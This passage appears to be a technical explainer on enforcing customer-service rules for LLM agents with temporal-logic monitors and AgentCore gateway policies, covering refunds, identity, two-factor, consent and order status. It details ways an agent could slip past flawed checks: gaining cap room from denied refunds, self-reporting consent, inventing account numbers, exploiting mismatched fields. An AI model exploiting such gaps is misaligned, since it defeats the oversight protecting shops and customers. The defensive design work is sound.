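The gateway allows a new refund of m dollars only if Spent(a) + m ≤ 5,000. In the formula, k identifies a single call, so a failure can be matched to the request that caused it. The three simultaneous transfers still can't all pass, because the first two count while they are pending. The refused $2,500 refund never counts, and if the card company rejects an allowed refund, its amount becomes available again. A call that times out should stay in the sum, since the refund may have gone through.

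A shop may not be able to write this in AgentCore. The gateway stores an identifier for each call, but AWS doesn't list it among the fields that a condition can refer to. Subtracting the sum of all error events from the sum of all requests instead would be dangerous. If the documentation is right, a denied refund produces an error event but is never added to the sum of requests, so an agent could request a $4,000 refund, have it denied, and gain $4,000 of room under the cap. Summing requests without subtracting errors is safer, though it counts refunds that failed.

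Even the better formula counts refunds from when the gateway allows them, not from when they are paid. Suppose the gateway allows a $5,000 refund at 09:00 and the card company pays it at 09:10. The gateway allows another $5,000 at 09:01 the next day, and the card company pays that one immediately. No 24-hour window contains both approvals, but $10,000 is paid out within 24 hours. A shop that wants to limit payments over any 24 hours can keep counting each allowed refund until 24 hours after it is paid.

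## Identity checks, two-factor confirmation and consent in account changes

The refund rules mostly protect the shop's money, while R1, R4 and R5 protect the customer's account and depend on what the person in the chat has proved or agreed to.

### A recent identity check

R1 requires O≤15 verified(a) at every action on account a. The formula is short, but the shop still has to decide which events count as verified(a). The bank example from AWS includes almost the same rule for transfers, written as a permit. The shop should write it as a `forbid`, for the same reason as with refunds, and repeat it for each tool that acts on an account:

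```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"change_email", resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 15m AgentCore::Action::"verify_identity"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

Leaving out any of the three conditions in R1 opens the account to somebody:

| Missing condition | What would then satisfy the rule |
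|---|---|
| The check succeeded | A stranger guesses a postal code, gets it wrong, and asks for the change anyway |
| It concerned the same account | A thief proves his identity on his own account, A22, then asks for a change to A17 |
| It was recent | The customer passes the check on a shared computer and leaves the chat open, and somebody else sits down an hour later |

According to AWS, the identity tool needs only an account number and no separate ID for the caller, because the gateway searches only the current session's history. The rule therefore assumes, as the third row suggests, that whoever passed the check is still the person typing. A shorter window makes that assumption more likely to be true, but the customer has to repeat the check more often.

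As with approvals, "once" doesn't account for later events. If the agent becomes suspicious and repeats the check, a failure doesn't change O≤15 verified(a). The condition ¬failed(a) S≤15 verified(a) blocks changes to the account from that failure until the customer passes again.

Formal verification cannot improve the identity check itself. τ-bench's retail shop accepts a name and postal code, which a former flatmate would know, so an event with `verified: true` means only that the details matched a customer record.

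### Two factors of different kinds

R4 requires more evidence when the agent changes an email address or payout account. Article 97 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) contains a detailed version of this rule. It requires *strong customer authentication* when someone accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that may carry a risk of fraud. This duty applies to payment service providers such as banks. An ordinary shop changing an email address doesn't have this duty, but it can use the same design.

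PSD2 defines strong customer authentication as the use of two or more independent elements from three categories: knowledge (something only the user knows, such as a password), possession (something only the user has, such as a phone) and inherence (something the user is, such as a fingerprint). A postal code does not count as knowledge because other people know it.

Suppose the shop replaces its postal-code check with a password, so that R1's identity check supplies the first element. Write passed(a, k) for a successful check of kind k on account a, and sensitive(a) for a request to change its email address or payout account. Then

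R4: G ∀a (sensitive(a) → ∃k ∃l (k ≠ l and O≤15 passed(a, k) and O≤10 passed(a, l)))

The condition k ≠ l works like s ≠ t in the rule about two supervisors, and stops a single password from satisfying R4. There are only three kinds, so a shop whose policy language can't compare two past events could list all six ways of assigning different kinds to k and l.

In *Independence of the elements for SCA*, the European Banking Authority answered that the two required elements must come from different categories, and that a second possession, such as a passport used alongside a bank card, can only be an extra. The questioner had argued that a phone reading the chips in both gives better evidence than a password and a texted code.

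The regulation that will replace these rules relaxes this only for inherence elements. A compromise text dated 17 April (Council of the EU, 2026) allows two of them if the provider can show its national authority that they are independent. A formula for this exception would need to identify each element as well as its category, since otherwise a single face scan could count as both. It would also have to assume that the elements are independent, meaning that a breach of one leaves the other reliable, because no event in the log records this.

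The same problem exists under the current rules. If the customer's phone stores the password and also receives the code, a thief who unlocks the phone has both, and the log still records both knowledge and possession, as required.

### Changing the phone number first

R4 covers email addresses and payout accounts, but it doesn't mention phone numbers. Suppose the shop still uses the postal-code check for R1 and counts it as knowledge. A thief who knows the customer's name and postal code can do the following:

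| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:00 | Response: identity check for account A17 succeeds |
| 15:02 | Response: the phone number on A17 changes to the thief's |
| 15:04 | Response: the code sent to the new number is correct |
| 15:05 | Request: change the payout account on A17 |

R1 holds at every step. R4 holds at 15:05 because the log contains a recent check of each kind. R5 also holds, since the thief agrees. From 15:02 on, the log was no longer evidence that the customer had the phone.

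The simplest repair is to add the phone number to R4, so that the shop sends a code to the old phone before accepting a new number. The Council of the EU's text does this for payment providers by listing password and contact information changes among the actions that need strong authentication. A shop can also refuse to rely on a number changed in the past 24 hours by adding ¬O≤24h phone_changed(a) to the rule. This gives the real customer a day to notice the change, but it delays someone who has just bought a phone with a new number.

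That customer needs another way to pass. The same text forbids payment providers from making authentication depend on a single method or, in most cases, on owning a smartphone. R4 already allows alternatives because it accepts any two kinds, whereas a rule that required "a password and a texted code" would not.

### Tying the code to the transaction

For remote payments, Article 97 also requires authentication to link the transaction to a specific amount and payee, which the industry calls *dynamic linking*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the details. A successful authentication produces a code, which the provider may accept only once. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and a change to either must invalidate it.

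Let issued(x, n, q) mean that the provider generated code x for a payment of n to payee q, after the payer agreed to them. Let pay(x, m, p) be a request to pay m to p using that code. The duty is then

pay(x, m, p) → ∃n ∃q (O issued(x, n, q) and m = n and p = q)

or, more briefly,

pay(x, m, p) → O issued(x, m, p)

Two equalities between variables express the legal duty to link the code to the payment. Suppose the payer agrees to send $120 to Ann and receives a code. A request for $120 to Ann passes. A request for $1,200 to Ann fails because the amounts differ (m ≠ n), and a request for $120 to Bob fails because the payees differ (p ≠ q). The rule that a change invalidates the code needs no separate formula, because the changed payment no longer matches. The single-use condition does need one, such as Y ¬O accepted(x), which means that the provider had not accepted the code at any earlier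 event.

The formula does not cover the payer's awareness. The event issued(x, n, q) shows which payment the code belongs to, but a payer could have received the code without seeing the amount. The European Commission's regulation therefore separately requires providers to protect the information they display to the payer.

The link between code and payment is looser for batches, where one code can cover many payments as long as it is specific to the total and the payees. On a literal reading, a code for $100 to Ann and $900 to Bob would also be valid for $900 to Ann and $100 to Bob, since the total and the payees are the same. Requiring each payment's amount and payee to equal those the code was issued for would prevent the swap.

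The shop can use dynamic linking in R4 even though no money moves. Let f be the field that changes and v its new value. The second factor has to satisfy O≤10 passed(a, f, v), and the text message has to include both f and v, for example "Use this code to change your payout account to the one ending 4410." Without the link, an agent could ask for a code to update an email address and use it to change the payout account.

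### Failed attempts and idle time

Two other duties in the European Commission's regulation are temporal rules. Providers may allow at most five consecutive failed attempts within a set period before they block the account, temporarily or permanently. To count consecutive failures, a monitor counts the positions t in the trace for which

¬passed(a) S failed(a, t)

where passed(a) is any successful authentication and failed(a, t) is a failure at position t. Every success resets the count to zero. In AgentCore a new session would reset it too, so a thief could get another five guesses by opening a new chat. The authentication service should keep this count itself.

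The other duty is to end the payer's online access after at most five minutes without activity. This five-minute window restarts whenever the customer does something, unlike R1's, which runs from the check. If "idle" means that more than five minutes have passed since the customer's previous action, access lasts while ¬idle S login is true. An active customer could stay logged in all afternoon under this rule, but R1 would require a new check after 15 minutes. The agent's tool calls must not count as activity, or the agent could keep an abandoned session open by itself.

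The regulation also forbids revealing which element was wrong after a failed attempt. A helpful agent might well tell a thief that the password was right and the code was wrong. The gateway can't stop this, because the agent says it in a message rather than a tool call. The safest design keeps this information from the agent. If anything is wrong, the authentication tool reports only that the attempt failed. It lists the kinds of element only after both have passed, and that list is enough to check R4.

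### The successor rules in 2026

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council adopted its first-reading positions on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament still had to adopt the texts. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. The regulation would enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it would apply 21 months later. If it is published in early 2027, most of its rules would apply from late 2028 or early 2029, and providers have to follow the current rules until then.

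The Council of the EU's April text keeps the link to a specific amount and payee, so the equalities would stay the same. The European Banking Authority would draft new technical standards, which could change details such as the five-attempt limit.

### Consent and its withdrawal

R5 requires the customer to agree to the exact change before the agent makes it. Let change(a, f, v) be a request to set field f of account a to the value v. Then

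R5: G ∀a ∀f ∀v (change(a, f, v) → (¬withdrawn(a) S agreed(a, f, v)))

The "since" makes agreement come first and lapse if the customer withdraws it. The repeated f and v make the agreement match the change, as in dynamic linking. For example:

| Time | What happened | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The customer agrees to payout account 4410 | holds (no request) |
| 11:02 | The customer asks the agent to hold off | holds (no request) |
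| 11:03 | Request: set payout account to 4410 | broken: consent withdrawn |
| 11:06 | The customer agrees to 4410 again | holds (no request) |
| 11:07 | Request: set payout account to 4401 | broken: different account |
| 11:08 | Request: set payout account to 4410 | holds |

withdrawn(a) names only the account because people who change their minds rarely list what they are changing their minds about. "Stop, leave everything as it is" should cancel every pending agreement. A customer can also replace one agreement with another. If she agrees to 4410 and then to 9034, both agreements are on record and the agent could still use the first. To prevent this, the left side of the "since" must also exclude a later agreement to a different value for the same field:

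¬withdrawn(a) and ¬∃u (u ≠ v and agreed(a, f, u))

Article 7 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats withdrawal similarly. It covers consent to the use of personal data rather than requests to change an address, but its terms carry over well. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Likewise, under R5, if the customer withdraws at 11:09, the change at 11:08 still complied. The requirement about ease applies to the shop's website. If a shop accepts "yes" in the chat but makes customers fill in a form to withdraw, its log would rarely contain a withdrawn(a) event, even if many customers had changed their minds.

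### Turning a reply into an event

The hard part of R5 is agreed(a, f, v). Customers normally agree in ordinary language, and a monitor can't evaluate a formula on a sentence. τ-bench's retail policy requires the agent to list the details of a cancellation, modification, return or exchange and get an explicit "yes" before going ahead. The "yes" doesn't specify the account, field or value, so whatever creates the event has to get them from the agent's preceding message.

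Even a direct instruction can leave details open. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules that interrupt an agent, using the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but a friend or a new employee might be too. The user has clearly consented to a transfer, but the agent may be about to pay a different Bob from the one the user meant.

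A second language model could read the conversation and record an agreement when it finds one. AWS has a related feature in which a rule calls a text classifier. The bank's rule refuses a dispute description if the classifier is at least 20% confident that it contains a Social Security number. That low threshold is cautious because a detection blocks the call. Detecting an agreement allows a call, so it should require high confidence. If the classifier misses an agreement, the customer has to repeat it. The threshold for withdrawals should be low, because R5 treats consent as continuing until a withdrawal appears in the log, and the agent may make a change the customer has just cancelled if the classifier misses the withdrawal.

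The shop also has to give the classifier the original chat, which has the customer's own words. In the bank's rule, the classifier reads an argument of the tool call, which the agent wrote. A consent check built the same way would read the agent's account of the conversation.

When the classifier reads the original chat, the shop relies on the classifier's interpretation of the customer's reply instead of the agent's. Suppose 300 customers a month reply without agreeing, and the classifier mistakes 2% of those replies for agreement. The agent could then make six changes a month without consent, and the monitor would still report full compliance with R5.

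It takes less work to let the agent report the agreement by calling a tool such as `record_consent(account, field, value)`. R5 then depends almost entirely on trusting the agent it is supposed to restrain, because that agent creates the evidence. The private bank's `approve_trade` had the same weakness. The tool does help when an agent forgets to ask, because the refused change reminds it. It also leaves a specific claim that an auditor can compare with the transcript. The shop could require the agent to quote the customer's message and have the tool check that the quotation is genuine. That would catch an invented reply but not a misunderstood one.

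The strongest option takes the agent out of the exchange. The gateway holds the agent's call while the shop's own website shows the customer what the call would do, offers buttons to accept or refuse, and records the answer. Wang and colleagues' rule for the transfer to Bob works roughly this way. When the agent tries to make a transfer and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the rule pauses the agent and prompts the user to confirm. But the transfer is only an illustration. They tested AgentSpec on household robots, self-driving cars and agents that run code, so their results give little evidence about whether customers read such a prompt before accepting.

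A button also makes it easier to ensure that the action matches what the customer agreed to, because the customer is accepting or rejecting the pending call itself. The website must take the details it shows from that call, since an agent that writes the text beside the button can describe one change and request another.

The shop still has to trust its website, and to trust that the person pressing the button is who they claim to be and has read the text. Customers are less likely to read it if they have to confirm every small change. A customer on the telephone may have no screen to press a button on.

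### A formula that holds without agreement

Suppose the shop uses a classifier, and a customer on account A17 writes at 14:00 to ask why a refund hasn't arrived. She passes the identity check with her password at 14:01. The agent finds an old bank account in her profile and asks whether the account ending 7315 is hers and whether it should send her refunds there. She replies, "Yes, that was mine until I closed it in May." Her "yes" answers the first question, and the account's closure is a reason to say no to the second. Because her reply to a request for confirmation contains a "yes", the classifier records agreed(A17, payout, 7315) at 14:03.

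The agent then says that it needs to confirm her identity and sends a code to her phone. She enters it at 14:04, and the agent requests the change at 14:05. R1 holds because the password check is four minutes old, and R4 holds because she has passed two different kinds of check. R5 holds because the log contains an agreement to exactly this change and no withdrawal. The gateway allows the call, and her next refund goes to a closed account.

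The monitor evaluated all three formulas correctly, but the log already contained the mistake, so a later audit of the same log with the same formulas would also miss it. The agent could easily have made the same mistake if it had reported the agreement through a tool.

The text message she received asked her only to prove her identity, which she was willing to do. If it had said that entering the code would change her payout account to the one ending 7315, she would have had a reason not to enter it.

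## Refund destinations and shipping changes that depend on order records

The rules on approvals, identity and consent depend on events in the agent's history. That history often doesn't show who owns an order, how the customer paid for it or whether it has shipped, but the company's records do. A *state predicate* is a function that the checker calls to read those records. For example, owner(o, a) is true if order o belongs to account a. The term also covers functions that return other values, such as status(o), which returns the order's status.

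### Adding records to the logic

Kamath and colleagues built a system, Agent-C, in which the developers of the tools also supply these functions. Each function takes the current database and the arguments of the proposed call, returns a value and changes nothing. Write Dᵢ for the database just before event i. Then a state predicate q has the definition

σ, i ⊨ q(x) if and only if q returns true for x on Dᵢ.

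A formula can combine this with conditions on the history. R1 needs the combination, because it requires an identity check for the same account, while a call such as `change_address(order, address)` names only an order. The owner predicate supplies the missing link:

change_address(o) → ∃a (owner(o, a) and O≤15 verified(a))

Kamath and colleagues use a rule of this kind, without the time limit, for reading order details. The agent must first look up the customer by email, and the user ID from that lookup must match the order's owner. In their tests, DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent follows a policy, let an agent cancel another customer's reservation.

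Agent-C's trace includes the values read from the database, which an auditor needs because the database keeps changing. Without them, an auditor who checks Monday's address change on Friday would see the order's status as of Friday and might report a violation that never happened.

Sometimes the checker can't get a value, perhaps because the order system is down. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated, or unknown if a necessary input is missing. The system holds back any call that would change data until the checks finish, but it defines a run as compliant as long as no verdict is "violated", so "unknown" passes. That is reasonable for unfinished reasoning, where the missing fact may still become available, but a gateway about to release a refund should refuse it if the verdict is unknown.

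### Where a refund may go

τ-bench's retail policy allows a refund to go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues write this as a condition on the tool that processes returns:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The first line reads the order record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had attempted the PayPal refund without this condition. With the condition in place, the agent refused the refund and transferred the customer to a human.

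The second line only checks whether the payment ID contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or who owns it. A fuller version is

refund(o, p) → original(o, p) or (giftcard(p) and ∃a (owner(o, a) and holds(a, p)))

where original(o, p) means that the customer paid for order o with method p, and holds(a, p) means that p is in the profile of account a. Suppose that account A17 owns order 5512 and paid for it with card_20:

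| Refund destination | Text check | Fuller rule |
|---|---|---|
| card_20, the original card | Allowed | Allowed |
| paypal_31, also in A17's profile | Refused | Refused |
| gift_card_07, in A17's profile | Allowed | Allowed |
| gift_card_90, in A22's profile | Allowed | Refused |
| gift_card_99, which doesn't exist | Allowed | Refused |

The last two rows may be harmless in τ-bench, because one of its tools rejects payment methods that aren't in the customer's profile. A shop that copied the condition but not the tool would lack this protection.

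Even the fuller rule leaves "existing" undefined. If the agent has a tool for adding gift cards to a profile, a thief who gets into A17 can add his own card and then ask for a refund to it. The card exists by the time of the refund, so the refund satisfies the rule. The shop can prevent this by requiring that the card was in the profile before the customer placed the order, which the agent would also have to check against the records.

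A true-or-false predicate is not enough for split payments. If the customer paid $30 with one card and $70 with another, original(o, p) is true for both cards, so a $100 refund to either one passes. To prevent this, a function that returns the amount paid with each method has to replace the predicate, and the rule has to check that the new refund plus any earlier refunds to the same card does not exceed that amount.

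### Order status as a state machine

R6 allows a delivery address to change only while the order is unshipped. A *state machine* is a list of the conditions something can be in, with the permitted moves between them. For the shop's orders, four states are enough:

| Status | Change address | Cancel | Start a return | Next status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Yes | Yes | No | Shipped |
| Shipped | No | No | No | Delivered, or returned if delivery fails |
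| Delivered | No | No | Yes | Returned |
| Returned | Yes | No | No | Shipped, if the shop sends it again |

R6 determines only the address column, and the other two columns are invented additions. "Returned" means that the parcel is back in the warehouse. An address change makes sense there because a wrong address may be the reason the parcel came back. As a formula, the address column is

R6: G ∀o (change_address(o) → (status(o) = pending or status(o) = returned))

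Suppose order 5512 is pending on Monday morning, ships that afternoon, and comes back on Thursday because nobody at the address knows the customer. The agent can change the address before the order ships and after it comes back, but not in between.

The earlier version of R6, ¬shipped S stocked, gives the same verdicts if the trace contains every arrival and departure, but an agent's history usually doesn't. AWS's gateway uses only events from the current policy session, the group of calls whose shared history the monitor can access. Warehouse scans don't go through that session, so no "stocked" event appears, the "since" formula is false for every order, and the gateway refuses every address change. With the simpler formula ¬O shipped, the gateway allows every change, including changes to orders that left last week, because no "shipped" event appears.

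### One change per order

Suppose the shop also allows only one address change per order. Using history, the rule is

change_address(o) → ¬O changed(o)

where changed(o) stands for a completed change. Using records, the shop could store the number of changes with the order and require it to be zero. The two versions differ when the first change happened somewhere else:

| First change | Verdict on the second, from history | Verdict on the second, from the record |
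|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the same chat | Refused | Refused |
| In another chat this morning | Allowed | Refused |
| By telephone, with a member of staff | Allowed | Refused |
| Requested a second ago, not yet complete | Allowed | Allowed |

The session history is enough only if every change goes through that session. Both versions fail in the last row, for the same reason that two trades could share one approval. Counting requests instead of completed changes would fix the version that uses history, but only within one chat.

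DoorDash's system for returns covers all these cases. It accepts one return request per order and rejects a second, whether the first is complete or still in progress. DoorDash enforces this limit itself, so it doesn't depend on what an agent's gateway stores. DoorDash tells callers to wait until the whole return is complete and not to report items one at a time. If an agent sends a request for only the first of three items, its requests for the other two will always fail.

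### An order that ships after the check

A correct record can still go out of date before the agent acts on it. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database while the agent works. That suits a simulation, but a real warehouse could ship an order after Agent-C reads the records and before its solver finishes, which can take up to two minutes.

Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* vulnerability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in tool-calling agents. Its method lists every ordered pair of tools and asks GPT-4o which pairs could form a check followed by an action that depends on it. At run time, a monitor watches for those pairs and can either halt the second call and alert the user, or replace the pair with a single tool that does both.

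The shop has three possible defences:

- A *freshness window* requires the agent to have looked up the status recently, for example within the last minute.
- A *transaction* is a group of database operations that take effect together. The address tool reads the status and writes the address in one transaction.
- A *lock* reserves the order, so that nobody else can change it until the holder releases it.

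The following timeline shows each defence on its own:

| Time | Event | Freshness window | Transaction | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent looks up order 5512, which is pending | The lookup enters the history | No effect | No effect |
| 10:00:20 | The agent requests an address change | Allowed: the lookup is 20 seconds old | The gateway passes the call to the tool | The gateway locks the order, reads "pending" and allows the call |
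| 10:00:21 | The warehouse tries to mark the order as shipped | Succeeds | Succeeds | Has to wait |
| 10:00:22 | The address tool runs | Writes the address, **breaking R6** | Reads "shipped" and refuses | Writes the address, and R6 holds |
| 10:00:23 | The gateway releases any lock | No effect | No effect | The order ships to the new address |

The freshness window fails because the order ships after the gateway's check. Even a lookup at 10:00:20 would have returned "pending", so a shorter window would make the problem rarer but not remove it.

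Putting the read and the write in one transaction closes the gap only if the database keeps other changes out from between them. Many databases don't do this at their default settings. A safer way is to make the condition part of the write itself:

```
UPDATE orders SET address = :new_address
WHERE id = 5512 AND status IN ('pending', 'returned');
```

If the order has shipped, no row matches, so nothing changes and the tool reports a refusal. The single combined tool in *Mind the Gap* removes the time the model spends between two calls, but a tool that reads first and writes a moment later still has a small gap between those steps unless it uses a method like this one.

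A lock helps when the status and the address are in separate systems that can't share a transaction. It works only if the warehouse's software also checks it. The lock needs a time limit, because otherwise a crash at the gateway could leave an order stuck in the warehouse. But a write that takes longer than the limit loses the lock's protection. The gateway shouldn't hold a lock while the customer decides whether to confirm an address, since that could take hours.

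The measured results for agents are modest. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that *Mind the Gap* reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a 66-task benchmark by combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools. The conditional write does better for R6 because it makes the violation impossible in the database.

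A shop can't always add a condition to the database its agent changes. If the agent redirects parcels through a courier's website, for example, the courier controls the database. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent has chosen what to click, so the same click could do something else.

### When a freshness window is enough

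Freshness windows suit facts that change gradually. AWS's private-bank example requires a market price no more than 30 seconds old before a trade, which is acceptable because a slightly old price is usually close to the current one. Shipping status changes all at once, so a record that is ten seconds old can show an order as unshipped after it has left.

However, that policy accepts a recent price lookup for any security, so a new quote for one stock permits a trade in another. To fix this flaw, the rule should repeat the security's symbol on both sides, as R2 repeats the charge.

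As with withdrawn approvals, the rule has to use "since" instead of "once". If the agent looks up order 5512 twice in a minute and gets "pending" and then "shipped", the second result must override the first.

### Arguments the agent made up

A language model can also produce an order number that no tool ever returned. AWS gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. The remedy is to require the argument to equal an earlier output. AWS's documentation does this for transfers, allowing money to go only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. For the shop's address changes, with a lookup tool called `get_order`, the condition would be

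```
formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"get_order"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.order: context.input.order
}
```

`output.order` comes from the tool, and `context.input.order` is what the agent now proposes. If the agent looked up one order and then names another, the gateway refuses the change.

A rule can fail if it compares the wrong fields. In the private-bank example, a trade's portfolio ID is supposed to match one that the client-profile tool returned. The published policy compares `input.profile_id` in the lookup with `context.input.profile_id` in the trade. The agent writes both, and the rule doesn't check the portfolio ID. An agent that gives the same profile ID in both calls could therefore trade on any portfolio, including the one that AWS's table of expected results marks as denied.

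A match shows only that the number came from a tool. Suppose the customer asks about order 5512 and the agent mistakenly looks up 5521, which belongs to a stranger. The tool returns the details of 5521, so a request to change the address on that order now matches an earlier output. The owner predicate catches this error. It also catches invented numbers, since an order that doesn't exist has no owner. Matching is still useful for a gateway that can't read the records, or for values such as a new payee's account, for which the company may have no ownership record.

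Neither check helps if the agent confuses two of a customer's orders, because both orders exist and belong to her. Only R5, which requires her agreement to the exact change, can distinguish them.

### Correct predicates and correct records

With the conditional write, the earlier proof about R2 extends to R6, so every completed address change happened while the order's status was "pending" or "returned", whatever the model did. The proof also relies on the predicates and the records being correct.

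Predicates are ordinary code and can have bugs. If original(o, p) compares only the type of payment, a refund for an order paid by credit card can go to any credit card. If status(o) reads a backup copy of the database that runs a few seconds behind, the gateway may approve a change to an order that has already shipped.

Records can also differ from what is happening in the warehouse. Suppose a courier collects the parcel for order 5512 at 10:00, but nobody scans it until 10:05. At 10:02 the customer asks to change the delivery address. The status is still "pending", so the database accepts the change, and the agent tells her that the parcel is going to her new flat, although it is already in a van and labelled with the old address.

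The shop can avoid this by adding a "packed" status between "pending" and "shipped", in which the address can't change. If the software that prints labels sets this status before it reads the address, a later change can't leave an old address on the parcel.

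## Checking each tool call at a gateway before it runs

"Once" and "since" can refer to events as far back as the start of the trace. Rereading that history at every request would make a gateway's checks slower as the trace grew. A monitor avoids this by storing a few facts about the past and updating them at each event.

### Updating "once" and "since"

To find out whether a condition holds now, the monitor needs only the present event and the values from the event before:

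- O φ holds now if φ holds now, or if O φ held at the previous event.
- φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held at the previous event.

The second rule follows from the definition of "since", which requires ψ to have held at some event j and φ at every event after it. If j is the present event, ψ holds now. If j is earlier, φ must hold now and at every event between j and now, so φ S ψ already held at the previous event. Before the first event, both conditions count as false.

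Each operator therefore needs one stored bit. For R6's ¬shipped S stocked, the bit becomes true when an order reaches the warehouse shelf, becomes false when the order ships, and otherwise stays the same.

If the operator has a time window, the monitor stores a time stamp instead. For O≤15 verified, it keeps the time of the latest successful identity check. It can discard earlier checks, because if any check is recent enough, the latest one is too. "Since" works the same way, except that the monitor also deletes the stored time when the left side becomes false.

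A minimum delay takes more memory. Suppose the shop wants customers to have time to reconsider, so it requires an agreement between 2 and 30 minutes old. A customer agrees at 10:00 and again at 10:09, and the agent requests the change at 10:10. The second agreement is too new but the first is valid, so the monitor has to keep both.

For rules with variables, the monitor keeps a table with a row for each account or charge. MonPoly searches these tables for violations. For R2, a violation is a request that satisfies

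refund(c, m) and m > 500 and ¬O≤30 approved(c)

The monitor starts with the requests at the current event, keeps those above $500, and removes any whose charge is in the table of recent approvals. Each remaining row is a violation and includes the charge and the amount. The order matters because infinitely many possible charges have no approval. Basin and colleagues therefore restrict negation so that every table MonPoly stores is finite.

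### Four events

The earlier rule that lets an approval cover only one large refund uses both operators:

O≤30 approved(c) and Y (¬requested(c) S approved(c))

The monitor keeps one table for each half. The first stores the latest approval time for each charge, and the second lists approved charges with no large refund gone through since the latest approval.

| Event | Recent approvals afterwards | Unused approvals afterwards | Verdict |
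|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00: Mara approves C88 | C88 at 13:00 | C88 | No request |
| 13:10: Mara approves C91 | C88 at 13:00, C91 at 13:10 | C88, C91 | No request |
| 13:12: request to refund $620 on C88 | C88 at 13:00, C91 at 13:10 | C91 | Allowed |
| 13:41: request to refund $540 on C91 | None | C91 | Refused |

At 13:12, the approval of C88 is 12 minutes old and unused. The operator Y refers to the previous event, so the monitor reads the second table before removing C88 from it. At 13:41, the approval of C91 is also unused, but it is 31 minutes old.

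C91 remains in the second table after the refusal, even though its approval has expired. Over a year, this monitor would accumulate every charge that somebody approved and the agent never refunded. Writing S≤30 instead of S lets the monitor delete these rows. The verdicts stay the same because the first half of the rule already rejects old approvals.

### Time and memory

Checking a rule without variables takes the same time and memory at the millionth event as at the first. With variables, memory depends on the number of rows in the window. A shop with 20,000 identity checks an hour needs at most 5,000 rows for R1. A spending total needs a row for every payment in the window, because each payment leaves the total at a different time. For an arbitrary formula, Basin and colleagues give a worst case in which memory grows polynomially with the number of events so far.

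Hublet, Basin and Krstić extended MonPoly into EnfPoly, which can prevent violations as well as report them (*Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, 2022). On random formulas and traces, EnfPoly took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on average, and its memory use stayed constant during each run. The formulas were not business rules, but R1 and R2 are fairly simple by comparison, and a language model takes far longer than 0.1 milliseconds to produce a tool call.

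A gateway has to evaluate a request before it knows whether the call will go ahead. With an ordinary monitor, it can save the monitor's tables, process the request, and restore the tables if the request breaks a rule. Copying the tables is slow, and EnfPoly was 4 to 20 times faster than MonPoly used this way. Restoring the tables also erases the refused request from the history. A shop that limits refund *attempts* therefore needs to record each attempt as a separate event that stays in the history.

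A language model could instead read the log and judge whether the agent broke a rule, but it is less reliable on long logs. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, asked models whether one event eventually followed another in an artificial log. Smaller models began to lose accuracy when the events were about ten steps apart, and at larger distances they did little better than guessing. Frontier models could handle this task, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a more complicated rule. Distance doesn't affect a monitor's accuracy, because unrelated events don't change its tables.

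### Which rules a gateway can enforce

A gateway can refuse a refund, but it can't make a supervisor approve one. Hublet and colleagues give a precise account of what follows from this. They sort events by what the enforcing program can do about them, using the example of a building whose doors it can close or keep closed. It can *suppress* an attempt to open a door and can *cause* a door to close, but it can only *observe* a knock. In the shop, the events divide like this:

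| Events | What the gateway can do |
|---|---|
| Requests for refunds, account changes and address changes | Suppress them |
| Ending a chat, locking an account, alerting a second supervisor | Cause them, if the shop connects the gateway to the right systems |
| A customer's reply, a supervisor's approval, a warehouse scan | Only observe them |

Some rules must always hold, and their verdicts never depend on the future. Hublet and colleagues prove that such a rule is enforceable exactly when it can be written as "ψ never happens", where every way for ψ to happen includes an event the gateway can suppress or the absence of an event it can cause. For R2, ψ is the violation above. It includes a refund request, so the gateway can prevent it by refusing that request. R1 and R3 to R6 are enforceable for the same reason.

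The rule "A supervisor answers every escalated complaint within an hour" fails this test because the gateway can't answer the complaint. It could instead enforce a rule that it alerts a second supervisor once the hour has passed. EnfPoly acts only when an event arrives, so a timer would have to generate an event if no others arrived. Similarly, the gateway can enforce the payment rule about ending access after five idle minutes by logging the customer out.

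They also prove that no program can decide for every such formula whether it is enforceable. But a program can check whether a formula is already in the required form, and every enforceable rule can be rewritten in that form, though sometimes only by hand.

A gateway could enforce R1 to R6 by refusing every call, so Hublet and colleagues also require an enforcer to be *transparent*, meaning that it doesn't interfere with a trace that already complies. They prove that EnfPoly's algorithm both enforces the policy and is transparent for the formulas it accepts.

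Refusing a call can break another rule. For example, a shop might require a support ticket whenever the gateway refuses a large refund, so the gateway has to check the rules again after each refusal and open a ticket. EnfPoly keeps checking and correcting until no violation remains. This always ends if no event is both suppressable and causable, because EnfPoly then never undoes its own actions.

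### AgentCore's checks and quotas

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the basic service in March. The service's gateway intercepted each tool call and checked it against Cedar rules. AWS added temporal policies in August. The application that runs the agent now sends a session ID with each call, and the gateway evaluates the rules on that session's history, including the new request.

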